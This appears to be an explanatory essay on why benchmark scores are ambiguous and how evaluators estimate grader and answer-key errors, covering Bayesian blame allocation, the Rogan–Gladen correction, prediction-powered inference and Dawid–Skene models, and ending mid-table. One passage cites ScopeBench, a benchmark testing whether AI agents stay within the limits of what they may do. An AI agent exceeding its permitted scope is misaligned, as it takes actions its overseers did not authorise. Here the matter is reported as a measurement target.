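Critics replied that one should compare whole systems of belief, including their auxiliary assumptions, or that a theory is open to doubt if it always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time. Many philosophers answer that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt a theory until someone produces one. A benchmark's makers cannot rely on that answer, because the rival explanations of a low score are specific and auditors have found many real examples of them.

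The argument from changing instruments fits benchmarks well. Three of the structures that give 60 accepted answers out of 100 make different predictions about the 40 rejected ones:

| True accuracy θ | Sensitivity q1 | Specificity q0 | Correct answers an expert would find among the 40 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 5 |

An expert who reads those 40 answers adds a new instrument, and the equivalence disappears.

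The benchmark problem therefore involves both holist and contrastive underdetermination. It is holist when the grader rejects a single answer, because the evaluator has a failed prediction and must decide which assumption to blame. Scores raise the contrastive form, since several combinations of accuracy and grading errors predict the same number. The underdetermination is permanent if the evaluator has only the grader's verdicts, but usually transient if the evaluator can also examine the answers, the key and the grading program.

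Ambiguous items are an exception. In the problem about Abraham's land, recalculating can't determine which total is the single correct answer. If the benchmark's makers intended one reading, asking them would help. Otherwise, someone has to choose a reading or accept both answers.

Testing an auxiliary hypothesis requires other auxiliary hypotheses. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that scientists can test these hypotheses and use the results to decide what to change. *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* disputes Leplin's claim that scientists can confirm auxiliaries independently, and objects that he is inconsistent in wanting to use only those that fit already confirmed theories. A similar worry applies to expert marking, since experts make mistakes, disagree as Ansari and colleagues' reviewers did, and may share assumptions with the people who wrote the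 key. Expert marking can still be good evidence, provided the experts are more reliable than the grader and reach their answers without relying on the key.

### Dividing the blame by probability

Logic shows only that at least one statement in the group is false. Some philosophers have used probability to estimate how likely each statement is to be false. They give each one a prior probability and use Bayes' theorem to update it after the observation.

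Jon Dorling introduced the best-known version in 1979 with an example from astronomy. The moon's motion was speeding up over the long term, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and correcting it left a discrepancy between the theory and the observations. Astronomers hardly doubted Newton's theory and instead blamed the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

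Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) simplified the calculation. Newton's theory starts with a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary with 0.6. If both are true, the observed acceleration cannot occur. If the auxiliary is false, the acceleration is equally likely whether or not Newton was right. If only Newton's theory is false, the acceleration is one-fiftieth as likely as when the auxiliary is false, because nearly all the serious rival theories also failed to predict it. After the observation, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls to 0.003.

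The auxiliary's lower prior is only a minor reason that it loses more probability than the theory. Dorling showed this by swapping the two priors. With Newton's theory at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. The theory keeps most of its probability because its rivals predict the observation no better. He thought social science was usually different, because plausible rivals that predict the awkward result are easy to find there.

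In this respect benchmarks resemble Dorling's social science. The rival to "this model is capable" is "this model is weak", and if the model is weak, a failed item is unsurprising. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model solves 99% of items of a certain kind and 10% sure that it solves only 50%. Suppose also that 5% of the answer keys are wrong and that a wrong key always leads to a rejection. The probability of a rejection is then about 6% if the model is strong and 52.5% if it is weak. After a single rejection, the evaluator's confidence that the model is strong falls from 90% to about 50%, and the probability that the key is wrong rises from 5% to about 47%.

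Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objected that calculations like Dorling's show only which beliefs would make it rational to blame one statement, not where the error is. Someone who swaps the probabilities assigned to the hypothesis and the auxiliary can reach the opposite verdict. She argued that scientists justify blaming an auxiliary by testing it separately, with a procedure that would probably have detected the mistake if the blame was misplaced, rather than by reporting their degrees of belief.

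Michael Strevens proposed another Bayesian treatment in 2001, partly because he thought the standard one assumed too much about how probable the evidence was under each combination of hypotheses. He tried to isolate the effect of learning only that the hypothesis and the auxiliary are not both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this idealisation is much stronger than it looks, because evidence often bears on a hypothesis in other ways. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two treatments and also prefers Dorling's.

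### How often a mismatch points to the key

A simple benchmark example satisfies Strevens's assumption. Suppose the key and the model make errors independently, and their answers match only when both are right. Of 10,000 items, 5% have a wrong key, and the model solves 90%. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.90 × 10,000 = 8,550 items, which leaves 1,450 mismatches. The key is wrong in 500 of these, or about 34%, and the model is wrong in 1,000, or about 69%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both are wrong on 50 items.

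If the model solves 99% of the items instead, its answers match the key on 9,405 items and differ on 595. The key is still wrong on 500 items, but these now make up about 84% of the mismatches because the model makes far fewer errors.

In general, if k is the chance that a key is wrong and s is the share of items that the model solves, then

P(key wrong | mismatch) = k / (1 − (1 − k)·s).

The next table shows how much the result depends on the two inputs.

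| Chance that a key is wrong (k) | Model solves 50% | Model solves 90% | Model solves 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

The likely cause of a failed item therefore depends on how strong the model is. When 5% of the keys are wrong, nearly every mismatch from the weakest model in the table involves an error by the model, but most mismatches from the strongest model indicate an error in the key.

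Assuming that the model and the answer key never agree on a wrong answer has little effect on these figures. On a four-option test where each wrong option is equally likely, the two would agree one time in three when both are wrong, but the results would still round to 34% and 84%.

The independence assumption matters more because items that are hard for models are often hard for the people who write the keys. Suppose that on the hardest tenth of the items 32% of keys are wrong and the model solves 45%, while on the rest 2% of keys are wrong and the model solves 95%. Overall, 5% of keys are still wrong and the model still solves 90% of items. But when the model's answer doesn't match the key, the probability that the key is wrong is about 46% on a hard item and 29% on an easier one, so the single figure of 34% is too low for the hard items and too high for the rest.

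Fitelson and Waterman's objection applies once the evaluator looks at the answer itself. The calculation uses only the fact that the answer did not match. If the key has "7" and the model wrote "$7.00", anyone who reads both can see that neither is wrong and that the grading program is at fault. A model's working can also show that it copied a number incorrectly, which is evidence that the model is at fault, whatever the prior probability of an error in the key.

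### Where the priors come from

An evaluator can estimate k by having experts check a sample of keys, ideally from the same benchmark. Estimates from other benchmarks are easier to find but less relevant. The estimate also depends on which errors are counted. For the GSM8K items that Truong and colleagues inspected, the starting estimate would be about 1% if only wrong keys count, and about 30% if any fault in the item or its marking counts.

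The value of s is harder to justify, because the usual evidence for it is the model's score on similar items, whose keys and graders may also be wrong. The score on the same benchmark doesn't determine s either, because it also depends on k. In the simple example, an answer is accepted only when both the key and the model are right, so the expected score is (1 − k)·s. A score of 85.5% fits a model that solves 90% of items with 5% of keys wrong, a model that solves 85.5% with perfect keys, or a perfect model with 14.5% of keys wrong. In these cases, the key is wrong in 34%, 0% and 100% of mismatches, respectively.

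People with different interests can therefore start from different priors and reach opposite conclusions about the same rejected answer. A developer who trusts the model will set s high and mostly blame the key, while the benchmark's makers, who checked their keys, will set k low and mostly blame the model. They disagree even though both have done the arithmetic correctly, which is the difficulty Mayo described.

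Her remedy is to test the key without assuming anything about the model. For example, several experts could solve the item without seeing the key or the model's answer. A Bayesian has no reason to object, since the experts' answers would change the probability that the key is wrong. If the experts were reliable enough, the original priors would hardly matter. The calculation remains useful for deciding which items to check first when there are too many to check.

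### A parallel with inferring preferences

A stricter version of the same problem arises in research on inferring what people want. Someone who loses a game of chess may have played badly while trying to win, or may have lost on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer can separate an agent's preferences from its irrationality by watching its behavior.

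Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function, R, which records how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

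Scientists often choose the simplest of many possible explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether that would help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Given a reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are among the simplest, including one in which the agent has no preferences and just behaves as it does. They also proved that reversing both the planner and the reward function, so that the agent wants the opposite and pursues its goals in the opposite way, gives an explanation of about the same complexity. They argue, without a full proof, that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. To find it, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation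 alone cannot supply these assumptions.

Benchmark verdicts also depend on two hidden factors, the correctness of the answers and the behaviour of the grader. The counterpart of a planner that ignores the reward function is a grader that accepts 60% of answers whatever they contain. With such a grader, a score of 0.60 is compatible with any true accuracy. The counterpart of the reversal is a model with a true accuracy of 0.40 and a grader that accepts every incorrect answer and rejects every correct one. Its expected score is the same as that of a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 and a perfect grader. The hypothesis that the grader is always right is about as simple as the hypothesis that it is always wrong, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the first.

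The parallel weakens when the evaluator can examine the grader separately, because evidence can then replace many of the assumptions about it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner is part of the agent, and the observer never sees it work on a known reward function. An evaluator can give the grader answers known to be right or wrong and count its mistakes, or read its code and replace it. For many items, correctness is also easier to establish than preference, since anyone can add up the price of 20 popsicles and 4 ice cream bars.

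The parallel remains close when the intended standard is unsettled, as in the flight-booking task, because no one can tell from a record of the agent's behaviour what the task's designers wanted from the agent.

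## Estimating a grader's errors from expert-marked answers

An evaluator can measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity using a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both experts and the grader mark. Once the evaluator knows both rates, the true accuracy θ is the only unknown left in the score equation.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It has four steps:

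1. Run the grader on the benchmark answers and record the share it accepts, p.
2. Have experts sort the calibration answers into correct and incorrect ones.
3. Estimate q1 as the share of the correct calibration answers that the grader accepts, and q0 as the share of the incorrect ones that it rejects.
4. Solve the score equation for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Suppose the grader accepts 600 of a model's 1,000 answers, so p is 0.60. In the calibration set, it accepts 80 of the 100 correct answers and rejects 90 of the 100 incorrect ones. Then θ is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71, and the published score is about 11 points too low.

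All three inputs are estimates with sampling error. With n benchmark items, m1 correct calibration answers and m0 incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00024, 0.00007 and 0.00082. They give a standard error of 0.048 and a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.81. The next table shows how more data would change that interval if the estimates stayed the same.

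| Benchmark items | Correct calibration answers | Incorrect calibration answers | 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 136 | 64 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.66 to 0.77 |

Using ten times as many benchmark items barely narrows the interval because it shrinks only the first term, about a fifth of the total. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from uncertainty in q1, which is estimated from 100 answers. The third row uses a rule from Lee and colleagues for dividing a fixed number of expert marks between correct and incorrect answers. This moves 36 marks from one group to the other, which narrows the interval about as much as adding 9,000 items.

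Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 test answers, 200 calibration answers, and a judge with a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.7. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

### Graders close to chance

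The formula divides by Youden's J, q0 + q1 − 1, so it magnifies sampling errors more as J approaches zero. In the next table, the grader varies while the true accuracy stays at 0.71, with 1,000 items and 200 calibration answers split equally.

| q1 | q0 | J | Approximate 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.53 to 0.90 |
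| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.31 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |

When J is exactly zero, the formula has no answer, however large the calibration set is.

A grader that does much worse than chance is easier to deal with, because an evaluator who has calibrated it can reverse its verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, and only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time contributes nothing.

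The share of verdicts a judge gets right is a poor guide to J. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge accepting most answers looks accurate whenever the model is usually correct. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts on 90% of answers but has a J of zero.

### Whether the grader is worth using

An evaluator could also ignore the grader and estimate the score from expert marks on a random sample of the benchmark answers. In the running example, 200 such marks would give an interval from 0.65 to 0.78, narrower than the corrected interval of 0.62 to 0.81.

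Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this, assuming unlimited grader verdicts and a large calibration set. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. At that threshold, the correction only breaks even, and only for a model with a true accuracy of 50%. When both rates are 0.95, the correction helps for true accuracies between about 6% and 94%. They then estimated the rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. None was accurate enough there for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

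### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), avoids dividing by J. It subtracts the grader's average from the experts' average on the calibration set, then adds the difference to the grader's score on the remaining answers. Suppose experts accept 143 of 200 randomly chosen answers (71.5%) and the grader accepts 126 of them (63%), so the grader's average is 8.5 points too low. If its score on the remaining answers is 60%, the estimate is 68.5%.

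A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the grader:

θ = (experts' share on the calibration set) + λ·(grader's share on the other answers − grader's share on the calibration set).

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the experts' average alone. PPI++ picks the λ that minimises the variance. With λ at 0.5, the estimate above is 71.5 + 0.5·(60 − 63) = 70%. If the grader is uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate moves towards the experts' average.

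Chen and colleagues proved that plain PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as plain PPI. Their proof assumes that the calibration answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated. The next table applies their formulas to the running example, with 200 randomly chosen answers marked by both the experts and the grader, and another 1,000 marked by the grader alone.

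| Method | 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|
| Expert marks alone | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| PPI | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| PPI++ | 0.66 to 0.76 |

Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,000 answers, of which experts marked 1%, 5% or 10%. With q1 and q0 both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They then compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and two equivalent methods, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the usual formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set alone, so these judges seem to have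 added almost nothing to the human votes.

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen, unlike plain PPI, stays valid when the calibration set has a different share of correct answers from the benchmark, as long as q1 and q0 are the same in both. In the first example, the experts marked 50% of the calibration answers correct and the grader marked 45% correct, so PPI would add 5 points to the benchmark score of 60% and report 65%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 71%.

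The better method therefore depends on how the evaluator got the calibration answers. PPI++ is more precise when they are a random sample of the tested model's own answers, but it can be biased when they come from a set assembled in advance to study the judge.

### How many expert marks a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) gives a limit on how far any such method can reduce the number of expert marks needed. The limit applies to every unbiased estimator that combines expert marks with a judge's yes-or-no verdicts and treats both as random draws, without modelling individual questions. If ρ is the correlation between the experts' marks and the judge's verdicts, the best of these estimators reduces the number of expert marks needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many verdicts the judge supplies.

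They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the tested model is correct. In that case, even unlimited verdicts from the judge reduce the number of expert marks needed by at most half.

A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still do little to reduce the number of expert marks needed. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge correctly marks 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge rejects 9 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 9 of the 90 right ones. Half of its rejections are therefore mistakes, and experts still have to find out which half. Here ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the experts', is 0.39, so each expert mark is worth at most 1.64 expert marks used without the judge.

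Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. On MMLU, they used each judge's own answers in place of the key, and on MT-Bench, they used GPT-4's preferences in place of experts' preferences. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often far below two. When the judge reported probabilities instead of verdicts, the gain also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

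They also showed that a judge relying on its own knowledge can rank better models lower. Suppose the judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If a model correctly answers those 84 and 8 of the other 16, it disagrees with the judge on 8 questions and scores 92. A perfect model disagrees on all 16 and scores 84.

The limit of two does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge that sees a reference solution may be far more reliable than the model it grades, although its verdicts then depend on whether the reference is correct. Dorner and colleagues also mention sampling separately from different groups of items as a possible way around the limit, but in their experiments this rarely gained more than a factor of two over sampling the same groups without a judge.

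### When error rates are known only within limits

With few expert marks, the estimates of q1 and q0 can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict both rates to plausible ranges. Under that restriction, they use constrained maximum likelihood to find the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the data most probable, including the expert marks and the judge's verdicts on unmarked answers.

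Shen and colleagues calculate the range for each rate from the expert-marked calibration answers. They start by treating all values of the rate as equally likely, update on those answers, and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. If a judge accepts 16 of 20 correct calibration answers, the range for q1 is about 0.67 to 0.87. More expert marks make the ranges narrower.

Without expert marks, the limits on the grader's error rates only confine θ to an identified set. Expert marks make it possible to choose among the values in that set, and the limits prevent implausible estimates of the error rates when there are few marks.

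On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe model replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and other strong methods that did not group the data, which means the typical error was less than 5% smaller. A version with separate error rates for answers grouped by the judge's confidence lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when expert marks were scarce.

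Wrong limits bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues analysed the extreme case of fixing each rate at a single value and showed that the resulting bias remains however much data the evaluator collects. For strong models, the estimate is more sensitive to an error in q1 than to one in q0. If 5% of a model's answers are incorrect, misstating q1 shifts the estimate 19 times as much as misstating q0 by the same small amount. Their theory does not cover the practical version, which uses the same marks to set the ranges and to fit the model.

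Sometimes a lower bound on accuracy is enough. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 attempts by software tools to combine conflicting edits to a program. The judge accepted none of the attempts that people had marked unacceptable, but only 64.6% of the acceptable ones. If it never accepts a bad answer, its scores are lower bounds on true accuracy. The reported figures imply about 111 unacceptable attempts, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its false acceptance rate could still be nearly 3%. The judge then graded language models' work, where the lower bound holds only if it rejects their mistakes as reliably as it rejected the tools' mistakes.

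### Whether the error rates carry over

Every correction assumes that the grader's behavior on the calibration set carries over to the benchmark answers. Rogan–Gladen requires the correct calibration answers to resemble the benchmark's correct answers, and likewise for the incorrect ones. If the incorrect calibration answers are obvious blunders, the measured q0 will be too high for a strong model whose mistakes look plausible.

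Incorrect answers are also scarce when the model is strong. If 97% of a model's answers are correct, experts have to mark about 3,300 to find 100 incorrect ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that models recommended were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the calibration set had only three items that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

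An impossible result can also show that error rates measured on one set of answers do not apply to another. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to 35 accuracy figures for judges, and 30 of the corrected figures exceeded 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%. This happened because the error rates came from a full set of comparisons while most of the figures came from easier subsets, not because there was too little data.

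When the expert-marked answers differ in kind from the benchmark's own, the estimate often still looks plausible. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of what they may do, and uses a judge to flag violations. On an existing set of 100 labelled runs, the judge cleared only 65.4% of those that most of the five human annotators considered free of violations. *ScopeBench* then had an expert audit 100 of its own runs, all of which had failed an automatic check. The judge cleared 90.5% of the runs that the expert considered free of violations, and *ScopeBench* used this rate in its correction. Part of the difference comes from borderline cases, since at least one annotator had also flagged eight of the nine runs that the judge wrongly flagged in the first set.

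*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined whether judges' stated confidence matched how often they were right. For several judges, the two matched reasonably well across all subjects combined, but this could hide large mismatches within single subjects.

Evaluators have a strong incentive to measure q1 and q0 on one model and reuse them for others, because each new model then needs no expert marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the error this causes when specificity can differ as well as sensitivity. If Δq1 and Δq0 are the tested model's rates minus the borrowed ones, and J is the borrowed value, the corrected accuracy is off by

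[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J.

Suppose the borrowed rates are 0.80 and 0.90, but the grader accepts 85% of this model's correct answers. If θ is 0.71, the corrected accuracy is about 5 points too high. If J were 0.2, the same difference in q1 would make it about 18 points too high.

PPI++ normally needs expert marks for each model's own answers. It can reuse one model's marks for another only if λ is set to 1/J. The formula is then identical to Rogan–Gladen, so the estimate can be wrong in the same way if the grader's error rates differ between the two models.

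On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, the true accuracies of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B differed by only 0.3 points. With Mistral Large as the judge and error rates borrowed from Qwen, Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 8.9 points behind (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6). PPI++ with marks for both models put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

On the biology questions, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that missed the true value.

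An evaluator can check for this problem by estimating J separately for each model. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that sharing them is safe. For mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction was still wrong. The check also needs expert marks for every model, so sharing error rates then reduces expert marking by less.

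*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 calibration answers per condition to correct the difference between two experimental conditions, and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger calibration set would narrow that interval, but researchers would still have to assume that the error rates from the audited answers apply to the target answers.

### When the experts use the same rubric

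The correction treats the experts' marks as correct, so its result depends on the standard they used. In the earlier example of faulty keys, 5% of the keys are wrong and the model solves 90% of the items, so a program that compares answers with the key accepts 855 of 1,000 answers.

If the experts also mark answers by the key, they agree with the program every time. The calibration set then gives q1 = q0 = 1, and the correction leaves the score at 85.5%. If they solve the items themselves and mark the answers without error, they find that the program accepts only 855 of the 900 correct answers, which gives q1 = 0.95 and a corrected accuracy of 90%. In the first case, the formula estimates agreement with the rubric and does not correct the rubric's errors.

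Published figures for a judge's accuracy often measure this kind of agreement. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures accuracy as agreement with each benchmark's supplied labels, except where a person has corrected them. When a person reviewed the items on which GPT-6 or the system under test disagreed with those labels, GPT-6's advantage grew by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared three judges with one person on 200 answers to medical questions, all under the same rubric. The person accepted 52.5% of the answers, and the judges accepted 50.0%, 54.5% and 59.5%. Calibration could align each judge with the person, but if the rubric credits a wrong answer, the person's 52.5% includes that error too.

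Experts can also repeat the grader's mistakes when they see its verdicts. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases their labels towards it. The judge then looks more reliable than it is, and the correction is too small.

Experts can avoid both problems by solving each item without seeing the key or the grader's verdict, though this takes longer than comparing two answers. For an ambiguous question, such as the one about Abraham's land, the measured q1 would still depend on how the experts read it.

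## Estimating grading errors without trusted answers

Expert marks are slow to collect, and few people can mark the hardest items. Without a calibration set of expert marks, an evaluator can still have several graders mark the same answers, or compare the results of many models on the same items. Patterns of agreement provide more information than a single score, but estimating error rates from them requires assumptions about how graders and models make mistakes.

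### Three graders on the same answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates when clinicians disagree about a patient's condition and nobody knows who is right. Applied to a benchmark, the model treats each answer as correct or incorrect and gives every grader its own sensitivity and specificity. It assumes that graders' errors are independent given the true label, so grader B is no more likely to accept an incorrect answer that grader A accepted than one that grader A rejected.

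Under these assumptions, the probability that graders A, B and C all accept an answer is

θ·q1(A)·q1(B)·q1(C) + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0(A))·(1 − q0(B))·(1 − q0(C)),

and the other patterns of verdicts have similar formulas. With k yes-or-no graders there are 2^k patterns. Their frequencies add up to 1, so 2^k − 1 of them can vary freely. The unknowns are θ and two error rates for each grader, which makes 2k + 1.

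| Graders (k) | Free frequencies (2^k − 1) | Unknowns (2k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

At least three graders are therefore needed to provide enough frequencies, but enough frequencies don't guarantee that the grading errors can be estimated. For example, if grader C marks at random, its verdicts add four frequencies but no information about the other two graders.

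Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 8,000 of them correct, and each of three graders has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. On average, the graders would give the following verdicts.

| Verdicts | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 5,832 | 2 | 5,834 |
| Two accept | 1,944 | 54 | 1,998 |
| One accepts | 216 | 486 | 702 |
| None accepts | 8 | 1,458 | 1,466 |

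With only graders A and B, the evaluator would see just four totals: 6,500 answers that both accept, 900 that only A accepts, 900 that only B accepts and 1,700 that both reject. These totals are also consistent with A making no errors, θ being 0.74, and B accepting 88% of correct answers but rejecting only 65% of incorrect ones.

That hypothesis makes B look much worse than A, although the two are equally good. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the same bias in medicine, where researchers often evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes errors. Walter and Irwig mention the temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right. An evaluator who treats the largest judge's grades as correct makes the same mistake.

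Adding grader C's results shows that A is not perfect. If it were, the three graders would unanimously accept about 5,710 answers, but they unanimously accept 5,834. Only two solutions fit all the totals: θ = 0.80 with error rates of 10%, and θ = 0.20 with error rates of 90%.

Dawid and Skene find the solution with an algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM). It starts from a rough probability that each answer is correct, such as the share of graders who accepted it. It then calculates each grader's error rates as if those probabilities were right, uses the error rates to update the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In the example, the algorithm gives an answer that two graders accept a 97% chance of being correct, and an answer that only one grader accepts a 31% chance.

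The mirror-image case, in which the model's true accuracy is 0.20 and the graders accept 10% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones, predicts exactly the same verdicts. To rule it out, the evaluator has to assume that at least one grader is better than chance. This assumption is usually easy to defend, but the verdicts alone cannot support it.

Rating scales need more data because each judge has more error rates to estimate. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model has 20 free error rates per judge, since it allows any true score to produce any mark. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five numbers per judge, one for reliability and four for the thresholds between marks. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other score-averaging methods tested. The method still assumes that judges' ratings are independent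 given an answer's quality and that no judge is worse than chance.

### Two graders and two groups

Hui and Walter found that two graders can be enough to estimate grading errors if they mark two groups of answers with different shares of correct answers. Each group supplies three free frequencies, six in total. If each grader's error rates are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns, the two shares and the four error rates. In general, R graders need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) groups, which is two groups for two graders and one group for three.

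Their example was two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They combined results for 555 people from a school district in the southern United States with results for 1,322 people from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In the Missouri study, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively, of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The agreement is close, but the comparison is not independent of the sanatorium data and does not check the estimates of false alarms.

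For a benchmark, the two groups could be the answers of two models, or one model's answers to easy and hard items. The two requirements then conflict. The groups must differ in true accuracy, since Hui and Walter's formulas divide by the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the groups are similar. A weak and a strong model would differ enough, but they also make different kinds of mistakes, so a judge is less likely to have the same error rates on both. Lewis and Torgerson similarly note that a medical test's accuracy depends on the population as well as the test.

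With six frequencies and six unknowns, the model can usually fit the data perfectly even when its assumptions are false. The same is true with three graders and one group. Adding a fourth grader gives six more frequencies than unknowns, so the evaluator can check whether the fitted model predicts the observed frequencies.

### Judges that share a mistake

It is hard to assume that language models make independent errors, because they learn from overlapping text and often from similar human feedback. Suppose that in the example with three graders, only 7,000 of the 10,000 answers are correct, and another 1,000 are wrong but so persuasive that each grader accepts them as often as correct ones. The totals in the table do not change, so the Dawid–Skene model still estimates θ as 0.80 and specificity as 0.90, when the true values are 0.70 and 0.63.

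The model separates the answers into two groups that the graders treat differently, and the evaluator interprets one group as the correct answers. If all graders treat a persuasive mistake as correct, the model puts it in the group of correct answers. Collecting more answers or adding a fourth judge with the same weakness would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses "correlation collapse" to describe judges on a panel agreeing because they share a bias. The paper measures how often a panel's majority was wrong on five benchmarks.

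| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 17 | 34% |
| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 6 | 19% |
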